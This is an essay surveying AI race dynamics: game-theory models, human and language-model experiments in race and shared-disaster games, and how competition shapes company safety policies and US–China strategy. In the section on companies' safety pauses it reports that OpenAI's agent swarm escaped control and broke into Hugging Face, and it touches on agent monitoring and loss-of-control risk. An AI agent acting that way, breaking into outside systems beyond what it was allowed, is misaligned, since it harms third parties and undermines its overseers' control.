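Suppose *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 20%, and safety research moves at half of top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow by 10%. Racing together is more profitable as long as the yearly risk is below 10%, which is the lower threshold. If the risk is above the upper threshold of 20%, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because a period of safety would be worth more than the lead it lost.

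This shows that profit-seeking firms can restrain themselves without a government, but the restraint may come far too late to protect everyone else. At a risk of 9% a year, the firms in the example would still race, and a disaster would be more likely than not within eight years. These firms count only their own lost profits, and would slow down sooner if they also cared about the public's losses. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader may keep racing anyway, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

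Faster safety research lowers both thresholds in this example, so it encourages restraint. Stafford and colleagues define safety progress differently, which is why their result looks like the opposite. In their model, safety progress makes a given version of the technology less dangerous to use. In this example, it raises the level that firms can reach without any danger, so they give up less growth by keeping pace with it.

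Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its internal models until it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 25%, the firms can sustain restraint at a 15% yearly risk if the delay before the rival reacts is at most about four years. At a 12% risk, the limit is about 17 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal models could shorten this delay.

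In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can stop developing but never restart. A firm that expects its rival to stop will want to stop too once further development would raise its profits more slowly than it raises the risk of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the time development reaches that point. If firms learn of a rival's stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

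Quick detection does not always help, though. When each firm suspects that the other may be a reckless type that never stops, the result depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever can both be equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is very fast.

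### Which assumptions decide the answer

A rough inequality helps in comparing these models. Suppose racing raises an actor's chance of winning by *u* and the chance of a shared disaster by *v*. If winning is worth *W* more than losing, and the disaster would cost the actor *C*, it races when

*u* × *W* > *v* × *C*

If racing adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning and 5 to the chance of disaster, an actor races only if the prize is worth more than a sixth of the loss from a disaster.

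| Model | Can one side's restraint lower the risk of disaster? | What makes restraint more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, if that side still wins | A large lead, low enmity |
| Tan | No | A shared prize, liability for the leader |
| Katzke and Futerman | Mainly if the rival also holds back | Confidence in the rival |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if that side still wins | A high perceived cost of disaster |
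| Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 | Yes, if that side leads | High risk, fast safety research, visible progress |

In nearly all of these models, a smaller prize for winning favours caution. Halving the winner's advantage lowers both thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model, lower enmity makes the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model more careful, and Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. This is the most dependable finding in these papers, and it doesn't require anyone to know how dangerous AI is.

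Whether the disaster is shared matters less than Tan's title suggests. The loss is shared in all of these models, and it still restrains the players in most of them. It drops out of Tan's calculation because *v* is assumed to be zero. That assumption becomes more realistic as the number of capable rivals grows, since the others can more easily replace a company that slows down. An agreement among all the companies to slow down would still lower the risk, so Tan's result is a stronger argument against slowing down alone than against such an agreement.

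How much safety precautions slow a project down determines how large *u* is for a given *v*. If they barely slow it, dropping them gains little, and even bitter rivals will take them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness adds little speed. Stafford and colleagues' warning applies here too, since a precaution that causes little delay may persuade a state to deploy something it would otherwise have left alone.

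The models seem to disagree most about the effects of information, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in what the players learn. Learning that a rival is just as capable can lead an actor to race recklessly to the finish, but learning that a rival has slowed down is usually reassuring, because the actor can then slow down without being left behind. Ideally, an inspection scheme would reveal whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit and little about how close it is to winning, though in practice the same evidence may show both. *information in risky technology races*, a forum summary of the work on luck and information, cautions against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

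Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on what each government believes, so these models don't settle it. Under the winner-takes-all assumptions in the first row of Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, a government races whatever its rival does if it thinks the harm from losing control would be only slightly greater than the benefit of winning. A government that thinks the harm would be ten times the benefit pauses whatever its rival does. Persuading the first government that the danger is real would do more to stop it from racing than offering it inspections.

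## How people and AI models behave in race and catastrophe experiments

In formal models, players work out which choice serves them best. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on rival governments, but researchers have paid volunteers to play small versions of these games. More recently, they have given the same games to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People follow the theory fairly closely in games about a shared disaster, but much less closely in race games.

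### Paying to avoid a likely loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it held less, they lost all of that money with a probability they had known from the start.

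A fair share of the target was €20 each. The table compares paying it with paying nothing.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10%, the groups that fell short were not making a mistake, because protecting the money cost more than the expected loss from risking it. The failures at 90% are harder to excuse, since reaching the target was worth five times as much as doing nothing. But a player's payments were wasted if the others paid too little, and each player preferred that someone else make up any shortfall.

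The players in this experiment could not talk, which is its main weakness as a guide to negotiations. According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), later work found that communication and inequality between players both change how often groups succeed.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate. They put 400 students in groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every group member, including the contributor. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. The groups played five practice rounds and then one round for money.

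In some groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In others a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, after everyone had contributed.

| What was uncertain | Average proposed target | Average pledges, added up | Average chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
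| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, each player's contribution can determine whether the group reaches it. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the group has 135, and the tenth player can prevent a loss of €15 by buying 15 more for €6. Holding back even one of those chips would save €1 and cost more than €15. This is a trust dilemma, and the pledges gave players reason to trust each other. Almost all players (98%) gave at least what they had promised. In each of the two groups that failed, one person gave far less than they had pledged.

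When the threshold is unknown, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the whole group, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Cheap chips alone don't reduce the risk, because even if everyone buys all ten, the group has only 100 and the loss is still certain.

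Theory therefore predicts that nobody will contribute when the threshold is unknown. The students did contribute, and more than a third of them bought all ten cheap chips and no others. But 16 of the 20 groups contributed no more than 100 chips in total, so they had no chance of avoiding the loss.

An expensive chip pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than six percentage points. For that to happen, the range of possible thresholds would have to be about 15 chips wide instead of 100. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that later experiments also found that coordination collapses when the threshold is uncertain, but that people still cooperate more than they do with no threshold at all.

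This matters for AI because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. Convincing governments that the loss would be terrible may not stop them if each can hope that one more step is safe. But the collapse also depends on the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose more than €95 each, an expensive chip would have been worth its price even with the wide range, and the game would have been a trust dilemma again. A government that fears extinction may be in that position, so the experiment is a better guide to serious but limited disasters than to extinction.

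### A race between two people

In the catastrophe games, no player could get ahead of another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other.

In every round, both players chose a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe one, which moved them forward by 1.5. They also earned a small amount each round. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose the safe step and 2 if both chose the unsafe one. If only one player chose the unsafe step, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units,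 worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe steps built up the risk of a setback:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × (unsafe choices / rounds played)

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The table shows one player's expected earnings over nine rounds.

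| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player takes one unsafe step, the rival none | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

One unsafe step is enough to win the whole prize from a careful rival, much as a tiny gain in speed decides the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If both players keep taking unsafe steps at the 90% level, they lose nearly everything. At the 10% level, both do slightly better by racing than by being cautious, so an unsafe choice there doesn't indicate a dilemma.

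From the second round on, players chose the unsafe step 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play. The 10% group is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it later and recruited different people, 69% of them South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

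The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. An unsafe move by the rival roughly doubled the odds that the player would choose one next, as one would expect from people who hold back only if others do.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had been safe, players who were further ahead took fewer risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.11). After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were further ahead took more risks. These findings were also exploratory, as the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed.

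The experiment's biggest limitation is that the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore shows that people will race at some danger to themselves, but not whether they would endanger everyone.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this race, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of them chose the unsafe step. The last row comes from an evolutionary model in which strategies spread if they earn more.

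| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these models made the sharp switch to caution that the theory predicts at 90% risk, but the Gemini models did become more careful as the risk rose.

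The other two models were Claude Sonnet 5, which was unsafe 22% of the time over the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which was unsafe 33% of the time. Opus raced in almost every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Two identical players earn the most by playing this way, but a player that is always safe would lose the prize to any rival that took one unsafe step.

Similar averages can hide different behaviour. GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe about as often as people, but its rival's last move was little help in predicting its next one, whereas for people it was the best predictor. People also varied much more. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three.

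Instructions strongly affected how the models played. The researchers told some models how much risk their company's executive would accept. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let such a model make its decisions could therefore make it cautious or reckless by changing a sentence in its instructions.

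The researchers also ran races between three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily as the number of companies increased. This is a weak test of whether extra rivals make a race more dangerous, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

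It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Changing the story used to present the same game raised its share of unsafe choices from zero to as much as a third. The stronger models may well understand more, but they could still be reacting partly to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

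Competition between strategies might matter more than any one model's habits. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites a study of a shared-disaster game in which three language models wrote the strategies. When players copied whichever strategies earned the most, larger groups ended up selfish and worse off.

### Models in AI safety scenarios

The benchmark GT-HarmBench uses stories instead of points. Cobben and colleagues took risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, and had a model turn them into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of a standard game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Fifteen models each played both sides, choosing once without knowing the other side's choice.

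On average, the models chose what was best for both sides together in 61% of cases. They did so in 77% of chicken games, 57% of trust dilemmas and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. The lower figure for prisoner's dilemmas fits the theory, since racing is the dominant strategy in that game. The result for trust dilemmas is more worrying, because every model was playing a copy of itself and both copies would have gained from restraint.

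Individual models differed enormously from these averages. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose restraint 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to textbook behavior, choosing restraint in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of trust dilemmas. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative. When different models played each other, results were about six points worse, and the loss fell mostly on the cooperative models.

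Much of the models' restraint came from the stories. Adding numerical payoffs to the text lowered the share of jointly best choices by about 11 percentage points. When the prisoner's dilemmas were reduced to their payoffs, the models chose the selfish option 91% of the time.

The researchers then tried five remedies on six of the models, which had a success rate of 62% without them. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the rate by 31 percentage points, the most of any remedy, while binding contracts raised it by 3. The mediator may have worked partly because language models readily follow advice, so governments might respond less. In the game of chicken, contracts raised the share of games ending in a crash from 6% to 38%, and an exchange of messages raised it to 26%. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on, as the theory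 of chicken predicts.

GT-HarmBench's main weakness is that GPT-5.1 both wrote the scenarios and judged which were good enough to keep. The players faced no consequences and could not respond to each other over time.

### From the laboratory to states and companies

Comparisons within an experiment carry over to governments better than the raw success rates do. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what players knew about the threshold and the loss, and the incentive they identified does not depend on the players being students, since a finance minister can also work out that a cut costing €1 returns €0.20. Half of Milinski's groups failed at a 90% risk, but that does not mean governments would fail half the time. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish cheats, which should help, but they also face lobbies and elections, and their leaders can pass the losses on to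 other people.

Small stakes are a more serious problem in the race than in the threshold games. Someone who risks a £2 prize may only want to make a dull task more exciting, and a 90% chance of losing it is very different from a 90% chance of dying. The people who run AI companies also chose to enter their race, so they may be more optimistic or competitive than a typical volunteer.

All the human players also knew the odds of disaster. In a real race, one government may believe the risk is 10% while another believes it is 90%. Milinski's results suggest that the first would contribute little to prevention, which could defeat the second's efforts even if both reasoned well from their own beliefs.

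Language models are poor stand-ins for governments, because one sentence in their instructions can reverse what they do. Their behavior in these experiments is more useful as evidence of how the models themselves might act if companies or armed forces let them make such decisions or advise on them. But each result holds only for a particular model and set of instructions, and developers replace their models every few months.

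None of these experiments combined a race for a prize with a disaster that strikes every player at an unknown point. An experiment that did would be the closest laboratory match to the AI race in the formal models, and it would be cheap to run. Ideally, the players would include company executives and officials.

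## What drives AI companies and governments to race

The founders of the three best-known AI companies thought advanced AI could be very dangerous. They built it anyway because they expected others to build it and thought the world would be safer if careful people did so first. In the terms used earlier, they believed that *r*, the share of the danger that rivals would restore if the founders held back, was close to 1.

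### Three companies with one argument

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk to humanity this century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly after agreeing to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's work out of weapons. In 2025 Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

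OpenAI began partly as an answer to Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). A month later he proposed that the new organisation aim to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). The founders soon distrusted each other as well. In 2017 two of them told Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, and that they didn't want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator either (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

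People who distrust the existing AI companies have repeatedly started new ones, adding competitors to the race. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he thought the probability of disaster depended on how people built AI, so a careful company could make the whole industry safer. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, both promising a safer approach.

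### Does a careful newcomer lower the risk?

Suppose a careless company would build powerful AI with a 20% chance of disaster. A careful newcomer would run only a 10% risk, and it has a 40% chance of finishing first. If nothing else changed, its entry would cut the overall risk to

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

But a new competitor also gives everyone less time. If this adds more than four percentage points to each company's risk, the world would have been safer without the newcomer. This four-point margin shrinks quickly if the newcomer is less cautious than it believes. If its true risk is 18%, its entry helps only if the extra competition adds less than 0.8 points.

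Nobody can measure these quantities, but there are clear examples of both effects. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour. They meant it as safety research, and it did make language models more helpful and less abusive, but it also helped turn them into a product that millions of people wanted. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and Google merged its two main AI laboratories a few months later.

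Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by then and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This restraint did not prevent the rush to build chatbots, because OpenAI released a chatbot a few months later. The episode supports the founders' belief in a high *r*. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a leading company held back today, because Anthropic was then a small company with no product, and its rivals had little reason to respond to what it did.

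### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic also depends on its influence over rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". In the example above, suppose the newcomer's methods and reputation lead the careless company to cut its risk from 20% to 15%. The overall risk then falls to 13%, and the newcomer's entry helps as long as the added competition raises the risk by less than seven percentage points.

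Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but Amodei gives no names or numbers and has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

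In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months later.

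Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that rivals may have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's because they faced the same pressure from regulators. The British government did ask leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But at least some of Anthropic's influence was direct. OpenAI noted in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. This shows that companies copy each other's procedures, but not that the procedures have made their models much safer.

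Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads the field, but that leading also speeds the field up. He says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission, and has also made many mistakes. Dubach points out that Anthropic nevertheless became one of the fastest companies at building larger models.

### What slowing down would cost a company

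Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives an unusually detailed view of the commercial pressure. The company's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue growth had fallen from about 144% to 47%, and that discounts and price cuts on new models had cost about $600 million.

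Computing power was the main reason for Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss. The company spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term contracts. Contracts lasting several years cost much less, but they commit the company to paying whether or not its sales keep growing. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

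If Anthropic had sold no more in the third quarter than in the second, but had spent just as much, its operating loss would have been about $6 billion. It could have survived that, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It would have had more trouble explaining to investors why it had ordered hundreds of billions of dollars of computing for customers who might now go to a rival. The effect resembles carbon lock-in, in which past investment keeps a coal plant running. But unlike a coal plant, a data centre can be used for safer work, such as running existing models or testing new ones.

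Share offerings add to the pressure to race. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, September 2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI shares fell after the companies' leaders called for slower development. Altman said at the time that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. Anthropic has tried to shield its decisions from shareholders by giving special classes of shares to its founders and to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. This protects managers from being outvoted, but much of the staff's wealth still depends on the share price.

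Companies also compete for staff. In December 2015, just before OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired, and proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In 2025 he said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company may lose researchers who want to work on the most powerful models if it slows down, or researchers who worry about safety if it looks reckless. Amodei's race to the top depends on the second group being large enough to influence what companies do.

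### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead becomes more valuable if AI can do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which more computing power and better algorithms multiply "effective" computing by nine each year. At double the rate of progress, effective computing would grow 81-fold in a year. A company three months ahead would then have three times its rival's effective computing, compared with 1.7 times at the old rate. It would therefore lose more of its advantage by spending three months on safety testing.

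The leader's advantage may also grow, because it has the best AI to do its research. But rivals can learn from published methods and hire people who know the unpublished ones. The supply of chips could also come to limit progress, and better software would only partly relieve that limit.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic was more cautious two months later, when it added a warning to its share filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress (quoted in Rijo). That definition requires progress at about twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. So either the speed-up Amodei described was still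 less than a doubling, or Anthropic was not yet sure how to measure it. The company had already revised the threshold in July and admitted that it was hard to define.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold. Its most serious level of self-improvement requires either an AI researcher better than any human or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, that would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes capabilities as "rapidly accelerating" but gives no rate.

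These statements come from companies that benefit if investors think their models are powerful. The filing is better evidence than an essay because companies can be sued for misleading investors, although lawyers tend to list anything that might go wrong in such documents.

### How competition has changed safety commitments

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its policy six months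 earlier, so companies can adopt similar ways of loosening safeguards as well as similar safeguards.

The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some dangers. If anyone can already use one company's model to design a biological weapon, a second company's refusal to help achieves little. But the reasoning fails for loss of control, because each company's AI is a separate danger. If two companies each run an independent 5% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 9.8%. If one of them relaxes and its risk rises to 10%, the total becomes 14.5%, and relaxing would still add to the total if the other company were more careless. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most uses of the clause for loss of control.

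Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had previously committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unless others do too.

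| Situation | What Anthropic now promises about its most capable models |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| It is in a close race with a careless rival | No fixed commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

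The first row matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a lead lets a developer take more precautions. The second is the kind of conditional promise that can resolve a trust dilemma. In the third, where the danger may be greatest, Anthropic has not committed to a course of action.

Anthropic gave competition as one reason for the change. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the company also wrote that nobody could yet tell reliably whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done little, and that no company could meet the strictest security standard alone. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones move ahead, had not yet arisen. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders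 thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

By their own account, companies have therefore changed what they promise because of competition. It is harder to show that competition has made particular models more dangerous. On 14 May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model to which it applied the standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic was trying to meet a deadline, but the company said it made the change because the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by insiders.

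The Decoder noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, testers who once had months to test a model now had days. OpenAI's new framework that month relied more on automated tests, which the company said would suit more frequent releases. Automated tests can be quicker without being worse, and the reports did not identify a danger that a longer review would have caught.

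Some staff have resigned over safety. Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of superintelligent AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but former staff told reporters that the team never received that much. Resignations show what some well-informed people believed, though those who leave are probably more worried than those who stay. Until May 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company, so outsiders may have heard fewer complaints than staff had.

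Companies have also given up substantial time and computing power for safety during the race, which does not fit a simple model in which any precaution means losing. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a swarm of its agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The company then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that training on hold. It also expanded its monitoring of AI agents, which takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored. In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

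Competition can favour safety when customers can see which models are safer. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its data, so every AI company has a reason to prevent leaks. But the bank has little reason to pay more for a model that is slightly less likely to help cause a catastrophe, because it would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Competition should therefore reduce frequent, visible failures more than rare disasters.

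### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

American governments of both parties have tried to stay ahead of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, including advanced chips. A month later the administration restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI.

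Policy has been less consistent since then. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. If the government were convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the other, it would be unlikely to sell China chips that could help build it. Commercial interests, and the hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, seem to have also shaped policy.

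Amodei uses the rivalry with China to argue against a full stop. He writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the American lead and on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. If the lead is *L* months, the United States pauses for *D* months, and a fraction *f* of Chinese progress depends on following American advances, the remaining lead is roughly

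*L* − (1 − *f*) × *D*

A six-month American pause would cut an eight-month lead to two months if Chinese companies could continue at full speed without American advances to follow. If half their progress depends on those advances, the lead would shrink to five months. A two-year pause would erase the lead in either case. The argument is therefore strong against a long American pause that China does not join, but much weaker against a short one. Export controls strengthen the case for a short pause because they make it harder for China to catch up during it.

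### Is China's government racing towards general AI?

China's public plans emphasise wide use of AI. In August 2025 its government launched the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. A few months earlier, President Xi Jinping had called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications.

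Several Chinese companies want to build general AI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described it as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented superintelligence as his company's eventual aim. But these companies' ambitions are weak evidence that the Chinese government plans to build it. Someone who judged the American government by OpenAI's statements would also think it more single-minded than it is.

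In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to have. A government that expected a decisive race to end within a few years would probably have wanted every chip it could get. Discouraging the purchases makes more sense if China's priority is to build a domestic chip industry that can support AI for decades.

This evidence suggests that China's government has been pursuing wide use of AI more than rapid development of superintelligence. However, export controls limit what Chinese companies can train, so a focus on applications may partly reflect a shortage of chips. A secret state project would also not appear in public plans. The strongest sign of such a project would be a large share of China's best chips moving to a single site under government control, which other countries might detect.

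China's aims could also change in response to American ones. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, they would have a strong reason to start the crash programme that American officials fear. Soviet leaders expanded their hydrogen bomb programme partly because of reports of an intensive American programme that barely existed.

### Could AI powers deter each other?

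*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will oppose a rival's bid for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the AI data company Scale AI at the time. If one state makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence, others can spy on the project, sabotage its training with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each state knows this, so none has much reason to try. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

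The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, while under nuclear deterrence they threaten to punish an attack afterwards. MAIM's threat is more believable in one respect, because a state may save itself by sabotaging a rival's project in time, whereas it may gain nothing by retaliating after a nuclear attack.

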